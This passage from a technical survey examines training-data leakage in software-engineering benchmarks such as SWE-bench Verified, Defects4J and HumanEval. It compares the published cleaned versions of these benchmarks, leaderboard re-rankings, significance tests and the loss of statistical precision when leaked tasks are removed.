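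| GPT-4o | 230 | 216 |
| GPT-4o mini | 160 | 143 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 89 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 21 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 5 | 2 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns. Llama 3.1 loses almost half its fixes but stays ahead of Mistral because its lead was large enough. The gaps between the open and closed models are less informative, since the closed models could generate five patches per prompt and the open ones only one.

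The drops also do not measure leakage directly. They cover only bugs that a model fixed at least once, which favours lucky successes, so a second run on the same unmodified code would also tend to give a lower average. This effect should be strongest in weak models, which fix many of these bugs only once or twice in ten attempts. The drops also leave out bugs that a model fixed only after the rewriting.

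Llama 3.1 had the largest drop, but this may come largely from difficulty with unfamiliar code rather than leakage. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research that found only limited signs of Defects4J leakage in Llama 3.1 and strong signs of memorisation in some other models. On GitBug-Java, a set of bugs from 2023, the rewriting did not lower the averages of Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, but these averages cover only 37 and 17 bugs, respectively.

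### Tools that do not learn

Conventional tools for finding and repairing bugs have no training data, so leakage does not raise their scores. A model-based system scores higher than a better conventional tool if leakage raises its score by more than the true difference between them.

That lets us put a rough limit on the error. *Hybrid Automated Program Repair by Combining Large Language Models and Program Analysis* (2024) presents GiantRepair, which produced 109 correct patches with StarCoder. A manual check found 23 of them in StarCoder's training data. If the check found every leaked patch, and GiantRepair would have failed on all 23 without the leak, it would still have 86 correct patches. A lead of more than 23 patches over a conventional tool would therefore remain, but a smaller lead might not. GiantRepair also repaired 10 of 51 bugs from projects outside StarCoder's training data,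 so it can repair unseen bugs, but ranking it against a conventional tool would require that tool's results on the same 51 bugs.

Private tasks allow a more direct comparison. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on finding faults in beginners' programs. One of their three datasets, BugT, comes from a university programming site on an internal network. They report that all six closed models outperformed the conventional methods, which rank lines of code by how tests behave. Leakage of these student programs is therefore unlikely to explain the models' lead, although the exercises cover basic algorithms that also appear in public code.

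*Test Wars* (Abdullin, Derakhshanfar and Panichella, 2025) compared three tools on another task, generating tests for Java programs, using 136 bugs from GitBug-Java. A tool reproduced a bug if its tests behaved differently on the faulty and repaired versions. The conventional tools Kex and EvoSuite reproduced 10 (7.35%) and 8 (5.88%) of the bugs, while TestSpark with GPT-4o reproduced none. However, TestSpark won more often at detecting small artificial faults.

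Abdullin and colleagues chose GitBug-Java to avoid leakage, but its bugs date from January to October 2023, and De Koning and colleagues give GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023. GPT-4o's training data may therefore include some of the fixes. Any leak would have favoured TestSpark, so leakage cannot explain why TestSpark lost. The study did not include an older benchmark, so it is unknown whether TestSpark would have won on one.

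Newer bugs can also be harder for reasons unrelated to leakage. Wu, Li and colleagues ran Ochiai, a conventional method for locating faults, on Defects4J and on ConDefects, their collection of programs from 2021 to 2023. Ochiai ranked the faulty line first in 14.71% of the Defects4J programs but 5.72% of the newer ones. Since Ochiai cannot memorise anything, the drop must come from differences between the datasets.

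A conventional tool can therefore serve as a control. If a model's accuracy falls by 20 points between an old and a new dataset and the tool's falls by 9, the remaining 11 points are an estimate of the leak's effect. This assumes that without a leak both would have lost the same number of points, which is doubtful for methods that work so differently. Ochiai lost 61% of its successes when it dropped 9 points, while a model that falls from 70% to 50% loses only 29%. By that measure the model lost less than the tool, and there is no sign of a leak.

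Conventional tools can also have an unfair advantage on familiar benchmarks. Abdullin and colleagues point out that developers have long used SF110, a collection of Java projects, to improve tools such as EvoSuite. *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (2019) tested 11 repair tools on 2,141 bugs from five benchmarks and concluded that all of them overfit Defects4J. Replacing an old benchmark with new bugs can therefore remove an advantage from language models or conventional tools.

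### Leaderboards without the flagged tasks

Wu and colleagues published counts that can be used to re-rank the leaderboard submissions without the tasks that BenchChecker flagged. On SWE-bench Verified, none of the ten best systems overtakes another in the new ranking.

| System | Full benchmark | Clean subset |
|---|---|---|
| TRAE, Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% |
| EPAM, Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 70.1% |
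| Lingxi, Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.6% | 69.0% |
| Refact, Claude 4 Sonnet | 74.4% | 69.0% |
| Tools, Claude 4 Opus | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| Tools, Claude 4 Sonnet | 72.4% | 65.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 71.8% | 64.4% |
| Prometheus, GPT-5 | 71.2% | 64.4% |
| Moatless, Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.8% | 64.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 62.1% |

The two GPT-5 systems tie at 96 of 149 tasks. Moatless is 0.06 percentage points behind with 112 of 174, but its score comes from a different set of tasks.

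Models of different generations also rank in nearly the same order on the full benchmark and on the clean subsets. Wu and colleagues list the best submission for each of 15 models released between March 2023 and August 2025. Only DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3 change places. DeepSeek-V3 scores 42.0% against Llama-3's 41.2% on the full benchmark, but 26.4% against 27.3% on the clean subsets. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.996.

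Multi-SWE-bench changes more, with a rank correlation of 0.79 for its ten best systems.

| System | Full benchmark (128 tasks) | Clean subset |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 (28.9%) | 12 of 58 (20.7%) |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 | 30 (23.4%) | 11 of 58 (19.0%) |
| Agentless, DeepSeek-R1 | 29 (22.7%) | 9 of 58 (15.5%) |
| SWE-agent, OpenAI o1 | 28 (21.9%) | 14 of 71 (19.7%) |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 | 28 (21.9%) | 10 of 58 (17.2%) |
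| Agentless, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 (21.9%) | 9 of 58 (15.5%) |
| Agentless, OpenAI o1 | 27 (21.1%) | 13 of 71 (18.3%) |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 | 26 (20.3%) | 8 of 59 (13.6%) |
| SWE-agent, OpenAI o3 | 21 (16.4%) | 7 of 58 (12.1%) |
| SWE-agent, Llama-4 | 20 (15.6%) | 4 of 58 (6.9%) |

SWE-agent with o1 rises from joint fourth to second, and Agentless with o1 rises from seventh to fourth. Unequal exposure is a plausible reason, since BenchChecker flagged 57 tasks for o1 and 70 for most of its rivals. But this also leaves o1 with 13 more clean tasks than those rivals, so part of the shift could come from comparing the systems on different sets of tasks.

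The published counts limit how large that part could be. If the rivals' 58 clean tasks are all among o1's 71, the other 13 are 3 easy, 8 medium and 2 hard tasks. SWE-agent with o1 solved 8 easy and 6 medium tasks in its clean subset, so up to 9 of its 14 successes could be among those 13. It would then have solved between 5 and 14 of the common 58, which could place it anywhere from first to ninth. If it solved the common tasks at its average rate for each difficulty level, it would be expected to solve 11.1 of them, about the same as the 11 solved by SWE-agent with Claude 3.7.

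### A paired test on the same clean tasks

The solution is to score every system on the tasks that BenchChecker flagged for none of the models. Researchers who want to compare only two systems can use the tasks flagged for neither model, which is usually a larger set. A full ranking needs one common set, because if each pair is compared on different tasks, system A could beat B, B could beat C, and C could beat A.

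Tasks that both systems solve, or both fail, do not help to separate them. McNemar's exact test therefore uses only the tasks on which they differ. If u tasks were solved only by the first system and v only by the second, the probability of a split at least this uneven between equally good systems is

p = 2 × Σ C(u + v, i) / 2^(u+v), summed over i from 0 to the smaller of u and v.

If each system solves the same number of tasks that the other fails, the p-value is 1. Suppose instead that two systems differ on 13 of 58 common tasks, with 9 solved only by the first and 4 only by the second. The first leads by 5 tasks, or 8.6 points, but p = 0.27, so a lead like this could easily be due to chance. If the systems differed on 12 tasks, the split would have to be at least 10 to 2 for p to fall below 0.05.

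TRAE with Doubao-Seed leads EPAM with Claude 4 Sonnet by 8 tasks on the 174 clean tasks. The published totals do not show how many tasks the two systems differ on. According to Liu and colleagues, neighbouring systems in the top thirty typically differ on 61 of the 500 tasks, a rate that would give about 21 of the 174. If the differing tasks split 15 to 7 in TRAE's favour, p would be 0.13. On the flagged tasks the two systems are almost level, with 264 and 262 of 326. If leakage affected this comparison at all, it seems to have hidden part of TRAE's lead.

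Scoring systems on a common subset compares them on the same tasks, but their ranking can still change because the subset has a different mix of projects than the full benchmark. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) reports that many gaps between the ten best SWE-bench Verified systems change when every repository has equal weight.

Some reordering is also likely whenever a benchmark gets smaller. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) accounts for this by comparing a cleaned benchmark with random subsets of the same size. It removed 314 of 790 question pairs from a truthfulness benchmark because superficial clues gave away the answers. The ranking of 14 models on the remaining pairs had a correlation of 0.915 with the original ranking. Across 50 random subsets, the average correlation was 0.961, and 8% of the subsets had a correlation below 0.915. Random removal could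 therefore have produced this much reordering. For a code benchmark, the random subsets should also match the clean subset's mix of difficulty and projects.

### Large gaps and small ones

Wu and colleagues conclude that the leaderboards still reflect real progress. The clean subsets support this where the gap between systems is large. Even on clean tasks, Doubao-Seed's best submission is more than 60 points ahead of GPT-4's. Missed leaks and familiarity with the projects could inflate the newer system's score, but they would have to account for the whole lead to reverse the ranking.

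A little leakage can reverse a small gap between two systems, but so can luck. Liu and colleagues applied McNemar's test to the top thirty SWE-bench Verified submissions, using all 500 tasks. None of the 29 pairs of neighbours in the ranking differed significantly, and the lowest p-value was 0.545. The ten best systems all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could separate them. Neighbours typically differed by one task, or 0.2 percentage points. At that gap, a model that gained two more tasks from leakage than the neighbour above it would overtake it.

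The top thirty systems are not all equally good. Of the 435 possible pairs among them, 194 differed significantly, and 41 still did after a strict correction for the number of tests. On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, 14 of 23 pairs of neighbours differed significantly.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether systems solved older tasks more often, which could be a sign of leakage. The ten best systems did so only slightly, with a correlation of −0.07 between a task's year and its solve rate, which is compatible with no effect. This is weak evidence against leakage, because most of the tasks predate the training cutoffs of nearly all recent models, so the comparison is mostly between exposed tasks of different ages.

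Faulty tests can reorder a leaderboard even when no samples have leaked. *UTBoost* (2025) added stronger tests to SWE-bench and corrected the program that reads the test results. This changed 11 of 45 rankings on SWE-bench Verified and 18 of 44 on SWE-bench Lite. If a cleaned version both removes leaked samples and repairs tests, readers therefore can't tell from a new order alone which change caused it.

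## What kinds of cleaned benchmark have been published?

Researchers use the word "cleaned" for several different changes to a benchmark. Some changes remove samples that a model saw in training, some remove tasks that reveal their own answer or have unfair tests, and some keep the tasks but correct or disguise them. Several of these changes are unrelated to training data, so a model may have seen every sample in a "cleaned" benchmark.

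### Removing samples found in a training corpus

Zhou and colleagues made LessLeak-Bench from the 83 benchmarks they had compared with StarCoder's training data. They deleted every sample that their annotators had confirmed was duplicated there. This removed about 1,530 of 109,000 samples, or 1.4%.

According to the published counts, 45 of the 83 benchmarks had no confirmed leaks, so their cleaned versions are identical to the originals. Another 37 became shorter, in most cases only slightly, and QuixBugs lost all its samples.

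| Benchmark | Original samples | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCloneBench | 912 | 508 | 404 |
| BugsInPy | 501 | 55 | 446 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 53 | 447 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3 | 161 |
| Defects4J | 483 | 2 | 481 |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 40 | 0 |

The paper does not give a download link for the cleaned sets, so a researcher may have to request them or repeat the search. Software can repeat the automatic part of the search, but people would have to check thousands of flagged pairs again.

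The cleaned sets exclude only samples found in StarCoder's training data. The cleaned Defects4J, for example, lacks just two of the original samples. Wu and colleagues used a larger release of Defects4J, with 835 bugs, and found 71.8% of its patches in The Stack v2, the collection used to train StarCoder2. They also found 67.0% of the BugsInPy patches there. For StarCoder2, these two cleaned versions are therefore hardly better than the originals. When a model's training data are secret, Zhou and colleagues recommend searching the largest public corpus available. This detects only the leaked samples that are also in the public corpus.

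Evaluations on the cleaned sets are hard to find, but the list of leaked samples has been used more. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the 108 leaked APPS samples to test CGMIA, a method for detecting leaks without access to the training data. They fine-tune a stand-in model on half the samples they draw from a benchmark, then train a classifier to distinguish the model's answers on that half from its answers on the other half. The classifier's inputs include whether the code passes its tests, how closely it matches the reference answer and how predictable it was to the model. They then apply the classifier to the answers of the model under investigation.

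CGMIA identified over 65% of the 108 leaked samples. A method like this could produce a cleaned version for a model with secret training data, as long as the model's interface returns token probabilities. At that detection rate, though, up to 37 leaked samples would remain, and some clean samples would be removed by mistake.

Duplicate removal is much older than these benchmarks. The MinHash filter used for LessLeak-Bench goes back to work by Broder, who published a paper on filtering near-duplicate documents in 2000. Developers of language models such as StarCoder use MinHash to remove repeated files from training data. Researchers who train a model on their own data can also compare the training and test sets directly and delete the overlap from the training set beforehand. Zhou and colleagues delete the leaked test samples instead because retraining a finished model is often too expensive.

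### Removing tasks that contain their own answer

The name SWE-Bench+ refers to two different datasets. In the 2024 preprint, Aleithan and colleagues used it for 548 newly collected issues. In a master's thesis completed in March 2025, Aleithan used it for 707 of the original SWE-bench tasks and treated the newer issues as a separate set.

Both versions begin with the 251 SWE-agent patches discussed earlier. The reviewers compared each patch with the gold patch and read the issue and its comments. The thesis contains a revised classification, with a new category for hints that point towards a solution without stating it.

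| | Preprint (2024) | Thesis (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Solution in the issue or comments | 82 | 57 |
| Hint in the issue or comments | No separate category | 27 |
| Passed because of weak tests | 78 | 62 |
| Judged correct | 91 | 105 |
| Resolution rate after exclusions | 3.97% | 4.58% |
| Meaning of "SWE-Bench+" | 548 newer issues | 707 original tasks |

The two resolution rates differ because the reviewers accepted 14 more patches in the thesis. The preprint also gives a rate of 5.49% in one place, but 91 correct patches out of 2,294 tasks is 3.97%.

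Both versions compare these rates with an original score of 12.47%, or 286 resolved tasks. However, only 251 of those tasks, or 10.9% of the benchmark, were confirmed as resolved in the test logs. The 35 unconfirmed tasks therefore account for about 1.5 points of the drop, before any tasks are excluded for leaked solutions or weak tests.

The lower rates are also not scores on a cleaned benchmark, because Aleithan and colleagues counted the rejected patches as failures but kept all 2,294 tasks in the denominator. They reviewed only tasks that SWE-agent had solved, so its score could only fall. A cleaned benchmark would exclude every task with a solution in its text, including those that SWE-agent had failed.

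Counting all these successes as failures also assumes that the system needed the help, and an experiment in Aleithan's thesis suggests that it often did not. The researchers took 64 tasks that AutoCodeRover, another system for fixing bugs, had solved with GPT-4o when the text included a solution or hint. They removed the helpful text and ran the system again, and it still solved 39 (61%). The published breakdown by type of hint adds up to only 37, so the true figure may be slightly lower.

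If SWE-agent had solved 61% of its 84 tasks of this kind without help, its rate would be about 6.8% instead of 4.58%. This estimate is rough because it applies one system's result to another. The researchers also removed some descriptions of the expected behaviour, which a programmer might need to understand the task. Some of the 25 failures may therefore be due to less complete instructions, or to normal variation between runs.

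Aleithan selected the 707 tasks by having GPT-4 sort issues into those with a direct solution, those with a hint and those with neither. The prompt included one example of each. Three developers checked the results on SWE-bench Lite and judged 86% of them correct. The selection removed 69% of SWE-bench, although the reviewers had found a solution or hint in only a third of the tasks that SWE-agent solved. Solved tasks should contain such help more often than unsolved ones, so GPT-4 probably applied a much broader definition of a hint than the reviewers did.

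Aleithan's thesis also describes an attempt to strengthen weak tests by having GPT-4 write up to 40 new ones for each task, using the faulty code, the gold patch and the existing tests. Aleithan ran these on 31 patches that the reviewers had already judged wrong or incomplete. The new tests caught 6 of them (19%).

The 548 newer issues are meant to avoid leakage from training data, as they date from November 2023 to August 2024, after the training cutoffs of the models in the study. They come from the same projects as SWE-bench except Django, which tracks its issues outside GitHub. AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o resolved 3.83% of them, compared with 18.83% on the SWE-bench leaderboard.

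These two percentages are based on different standards. For the newer issues, the thesis counts only patches that reviewers accepted, and on average they rejected 68% of the patches that had passed the tests. The leaderboard counts every patch that passes the tests. If the average applies to AutoCodeRover, about 12% of its patches passed the tests, and the drop from 18.83% is much smaller. Manual review also makes the results less stable. SWE-agent's rate on the newer issues is 0.55% in the preprint and 1.99% in the thesis, or about 3 and 11 solved issues.

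### Removing faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified has the best-documented selection process of the cleaned versions described here. OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Candidates first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers independently gave each task two scores from 0 to 3, for how unclear its description was and how likely its tests were to reject a valid solution.

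For example, one rejected task came from a scikit-learn issue about the library ignoring a setting called `copy`. The tests required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the developers agreed on later, so a model that saw only the issue had almost no chance of producing it.

OpenAI removed a task if any of the three reviewers gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major problem. If each reviewer independently rejected 10% of sound tasks by mistake, this strict rule would remove about 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI acknowledges that the process probably removed too many tasks.

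The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Filtering out tasks with these or other problems removed 68.3% of the total and left about 539. OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, then chose the rest at random to reach 500.

Removing faulty tasks can raise scores, unlike removing leaked samples, which usually lowers them. GPT-4o's best score with an open-source scaffold rose from 16% on SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Part of the rise comes from Verified's larger share of easy tasks. But OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the review had removed tasks that were nearly impossible to solve as written.

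The review did not cover leakage. OpenAI warned that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, and Zhou and colleagues' search of StarCoder's training data supports this. They found leaks in 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified and 8.7% of SWE-bench. They counted 2,520 SWE-bench tasks instead of the usual 2,294, probably because they included a separate development set. If the 53 leaked Verified tasks are among the 220 leaked SWE-bench tasks, then 167 of the other 2,020 tasks leaked, or 8.3%. The difference between 10.6% and 8.3% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). Selecting for quality therefore did not reduce the measured leakage, but there is no good evidence that it increased it.

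SWE-bench Verified also retained tasks with a solution in the text. In the preprint, Aleithan and colleagues found such solutions in 37 of the 112 Verified tasks that SWE-agent had solved (33.0%), almost the same share as in the full benchmark. Weak tests affected 22.3% of the solved Verified tasks, compared with 31.1% of those in the full benchmark. OpenAI's reviewers had scored whether tests were too strict, but could report weak tests only in an additional comment.

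### Repairing tasks and tests

Researchers can correct a faulty task instead of removing it. Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, did this for HumanEval and called the result HumanEvalNext. They corrected errors, added tests and made the problems harder. They also made the problems easier to convert into other programming languages.

One of the errors is in problem 47, which asks for a function that finds the median of a list. Its description gives 15 as the median of `[-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20]`. When the list is sorted, the two middle numbers are 6 and 10, so the median is 8. Koohestani and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo about this problem and it also gave 15, which they consider a possible sign of contamination. An unusual error is better evidence of memorisation than a correct answer, but only if the model could not have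 copied the error from the prompt.

Earlier variants of HumanEval kept such errors. Koohestani and colleagues report that versions in other languages reproduced them. Researchers who added tests calculated the expected results from the original reference solutions, some of which were wrong, so the new tests could require wrong answers.

Ten open code models scored 31.22% lower on average on HumanEvalNext than on HumanEval. The median drop was 26.0%, so some models dropped much more than most. According to the abstract, the average drop relative to HumanEvalPlus, an earlier version with about 80 times as many tests as HumanEval, was 19.94%.

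These drops do not measure leakage, because a model with no exposure to HumanEval would probably also score lower on the new version. Newer models were already close to 100% on HumanEval, and Koohestani and colleagues deliberately made the new version harder. To separate the causes, researchers would need results from a version with only the corrections, another with the extra tests and a third with the harder problems. Some exposure may also remain, because a HumanEval solution that a model has learned may still help it solve the revised problem.

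### Rewriting a project to hide its origin

Rewriting keeps the task but changes its appearance, so a model is less likely to recognise it. De Koning and colleagues did this with single functions from Defects4J. Chen, Yang and colleagues used a method called SchrodingerRepo to do it with the whole repositories in SWE-bench Verified.

One language model rewords an issue, and another checks that the new wording keeps every requirement. A program then replaces the project's own names but leaves those from Python and external libraries unchanged. It splits long names into parts and replaces each part consistently, so if `Query` becomes `Ledger` in one name, it does so in all of them.

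The files themselves keep their original names. When the model reads a file, the program replaces the names with disguised ones, and when the model issues a command, the program changes them back. The tests can therefore run in the original environment.

To reorder a file without breaking the code, the program finds which definitions must come before others and then picks a random order that meets those constraints. For each kind of change, reviewers compared 100 randomly chosen tasks with the originals.

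A random seed determines the disguise, so researchers can create a new version for every evaluation and avoid relying on a fixed cleaned version, which can itself end up in training data. However, the bug and the logic of the fix stay the same. The Django login task would still require a check for a missing username or password, so a model that has memorized the idea behind the fix could still use it.

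Rewriting can also make a task harder for a model that has never seen it. For example, renaming `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite` replaces a name that suggests database queries with one that suggests accounting. The earlier finding that pass@1 fell on SWE-bench Verified but not on newer tasks suggests that this effect is small.

But the disguise makes models take more actions. On SWE-bench Verified, they spent 82% to 84% of their additional actions exploring the project. On SWE-QA, a set of questions about code repositories, the disguise increased the number of actions by 18% to 43% and lowered answer quality by up to 4.64 points. In an evaluation with a tight limit on steps or cost, the extra actions could lower scores even without leakage.

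### Publishing a list of tasks to exclude

Researchers can also leave the benchmark unchanged and publish a list of tasks to exclude, with the reason for each. Others can then reject exclusions they disagree with, and can recalculate existing results without running the models again if they have the result for each task. Similarly, OpenAI released its reviewers' scores for SWE-bench tasks, so a researcher who finds the exclusion rule for SWE-bench Verified too strict can choose a different one.

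*One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training software engineering agents, combines two such audits of SWE-Bench Pro. It excludes 113 of the 731 public tasks and calls the remaining set Pro-618:

| Reason for exclusion | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Automated checks found evidence of an unclear or ambiguous specification | 83 |
| Models from two different families found the description incomplete | 26 |
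| The gold patch failed when the auditors ran the tests again | 3 |
| An OpenAI audit found a mismatch between the description and the tests | 1 |

The evidence is strongest for the three tasks whose gold patch fails, because anyone can rerun the tests. The 26 exclusions based on models' judgement are more open to dispute. Pro-618 has fewer faulty tasks than SWE-Bench Pro, but it is not necessarily less contaminated, because none of the 113 exclusions concerns leakage.

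*Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), a comparison of debugging tools for language models, keeps all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and counts those with known faults as failures instead of removing them. If a benchmark has N tasks, F of them known to be faulty, and a system solves s of the others, its score is s/N by this method and s/(N − F) if the faulty tasks are excluded.

Suppose 50 of the 500 tasks are faulty and a system solves 360 of the other 450. Its score is 72% if the faulty tasks count as failures and 80% if they are removed. Both methods rank systems in the same order, because every score changes by the same factor. But a reader who compares scores from two papers that use different methods could mistake the 8-point difference for a real improvement.

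*Pdb or Not to Be* also removes the git history that could reveal the gold patch during the test. Changing which tasks are included would not prevent this kind of leak.

### What each kind of cleaning covers

The table compares the cleaned versions by what remains in them and the models they suit.

| Cleaned version | What it removes or changes | What it leaves in | Models for which it is valid |
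|---|---|---|---|
| LessLeak-Bench | Samples with a confirmed duplicate in StarCoder's training data | Leaks that the search missed, and faulty tasks | StarCoder, and models built on it if their later training added no leaks |
| SWE-Bench+ (707 original tasks) | Tasks with a solution or hint in the text, as judged by GPT-4 | Leaked samples and most weak tests | Any model, but with no protection against leaks from training |
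| SWE-Bench+ (548 newer issues) | All older tasks | Weak tests | Models with a training cutoff no later than October 2023 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Tasks with unclear descriptions or unfair tests | Leaked samples, solutions in the text and some faulty tests | Any model, but with no protection against leaks from training |
| HumanEvalNext | Wrong solutions, wrong tests and gaps in the tests | Problems that resemble the originals | Any model, but with only limited protection against leaks |
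| SchrodingerRepo | Familiar names, wording and code layout | The original bug and the logic of its fix | Any model that does not recognise the disguised task |
| Pro-618 | Tasks with published evidence of a fault | Leaked samples and faults that the audits missed | Any model, but with no protection against leaks from training |

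## What is lost when samples are removed?

Removing leaked samples makes a score less biased but also less precise, because it is calculated from fewer tasks. The remaining tasks may also differ from the original set in difficulty or subject, so a score can change for reasons unrelated to leakage. How much is lost depends on the filter. LessLeak-Bench removes 53 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whereas BenchChecker removes 326 for Doubao-Seed, the model used by the best system in the BenchChecker study.

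### Fewer tasks, wider margins

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. Another sample would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures how much such scores typically vary. For a pass rate p on n tasks, it is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

TRAE with Doubao-Seed resolved 78.8% of the 500 tasks, so the standard error of its pass rate is √(0.788 × 0.212 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. If it had the same pass rate on the 447 tasks that LessLeak-Bench keeps, the standard error would be 1.9 points. The system resolved 74.7% of the 174 tasks that BenchChecker leaves, with a standard error of 3.3 points. The 95% confidence interval for those tasks is about 68% to 81%, compared with 75% to 82% on the full benchmark.

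If two systems' results are independent, for example because each system attempted a different random selection of tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or about 1.4 times that of one score. If both systems attempt the same tasks, the difference varies less, because many tasks are easy or hard for both. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, examined pairs of systems on SWE-bench Verified and other benchmarks and found that the standard error of this paired difference was usually about the same as that of a single score.

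Miller defines the minimum detectable effect as the true gap that a study would find with a given probability. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, this effect is (1.96 + 0.84) × SE, where SE is the standard error of the difference. The table applies this formula to the three sets, using Wang's rule for the paired results.

| Tasks | Pass rate | Standard error | Detectable gap, independent | Detectable gap, paired |
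|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 78.8% | 1.8 points | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| 447 left by LessLeak-Bench | 78.8% (assumed) | 1.9 points | 7.7 points | 5.4 points |
| 174 left by BenchChecker | 74.7% | 3.3 points | 13.1 points | 9.2 points |

The smaller removal barely reduces precision. The larger one nearly doubles the smallest gap between two systems that a study can reliably detect. But even the full benchmark is too small for many of the comparisons researchers make with it. Reliably detecting a paired gap of 2 points at this pass rate would take about 3,300 tasks.

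A paired comparison can detect somewhat smaller gaps between very similar systems than the table suggests. Liu and colleagues found that systems ranked next to each other in the top thirty typically differ on 61 of the 500 tasks. At that rate, the smallest detectable gap is 4.4 points on 500 tasks and 7.4 points on 174.

Removing a task affects a ranking only if some systems solve it and others fail it. On the full benchmark, the ten best systems differed on 164 tasks. In the study by Wu and colleagues, which may have used a different top ten, all ten systems solved the same 61 clean tasks and failed the same 25. At most 149 tasks were clean for all ten, so the systems could differ on no more than 63 clean tasks.

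These calculations treat the tasks as independent, but tasks from the same project have much in common. Miller corrects for this by adding the shared variation within each group:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)),

where s_i and s_j are the scores on two different tasks, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all ordered pairs of tasks from the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one.

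SWE-bench Verified draws on only 12 projects. If they were equally large and results within a project had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error would be about 3.2 points for 500 tasks and 4.3 for 174. The filter would then raise the standard error by about a third instead of 80%, because additional tasks from one project give little information about how a system would do on other projects.

### Running the remaining tasks more often

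A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of tasks. If researchers run each task K times and average the results, the variance of the difference between two systems is

(D + P/K) / n,

where D is the data variance and P the prediction variance. More attempts reduce only the second part.

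Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two models trained from the same starting point. The standard error from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of that from varying answers, so P, the variance from varying answers, was about 36 times D, the variance from the choice of tasks. In that case, two extra attempts per task would make up for the lost precision, since three attempts at 174 tasks give a variance of 13D/174 = 0.075D and one attempt at 500 tasks gives 37D/500 = 0.074D.

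D is larger for less similar models because they differ more in which tasks are hard for them. For typical pairs of models on HumanEval, Wang estimates that averaging lowers the paired standard error from 4 points to between 1 and 2. If the error fell to 2 points, D would be a quarter of the total variance. With the same proportions on SWE-bench Verified, 174 tasks would need eight attempts each to match the precision of a single run of all 500. If D were more than 35% of the total variance, no number of attempts would be enough.

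Repeated runs are useful even when no samples are removed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites measurements by Bjarnason and colleagues, in which single-run pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. If those runs cover 500 tasks, a set of 174 equally variable tasks would need about 26 runs to detect the 2-point improvement and 103 to detect the 1-point improvement. The total number of task attempts would be about the same, so the smaller set need not cost more to run.

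However, these run counts apply only to the difference on a fixed set of tasks. They do not account for data noise, and more runs cannot correct for a set that differs systematically from the original.

### Which tasks survive

BenchChecker's filter keeps a much larger share of the tasks rated at one to four hours than of shorter tasks. The counts below are for Doubao-Seed.

| Estimated time for a developer | Original tasks | Clean tasks | Share kept |
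|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 57 | 29% |
| 15–60 minutes | 261 | 91 | 35% |
| 1–4 hours | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Removing the samples raises the share of tasks rated as taking one to four hours from 8.4% of the benchmark to 14.4%. It leaves 25 of these tasks, whereas removing the same number of samples at random would leave about 15, and would leave 25 or more less than once in a thousand times.

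This is probably because BenchChecker's matching rule requires every part of a fix to survive until the training cutoff. If each part independently has a 90% chance of surviving, a fix with five parts survives intact only 59% of the time. Long fixes are therefore more likely to count as clean, even if the model was trained on an older copy that contained them.

Tasks with overwritten fixes may also come from bugs whose first fix was unsatisfactory, or may more often require changes to several files, which are difficult for leading systems. Among the clean tasks, 49 of the 61 that all ten systems solved needed changes to a single file, while 15 of the 25 that all ten failed needed changes to several.

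*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that easy questions are generally more likely to leak, because specialists write the hard ones under controlled conditions and share them less widely. Easy tasks also leaked more in SWE-bench Verified, even though its hard tasks were just as public. Multi-SWE-bench does not show this pattern. For most recent models, BenchChecker keeps 56% of its easy tasks, 35% of its medium ones and 56% of its hard ones. Researchers therefore have to check how removal changes the mix of difficulties in each benchmark instead of assuming that it makes the benchmark harder.

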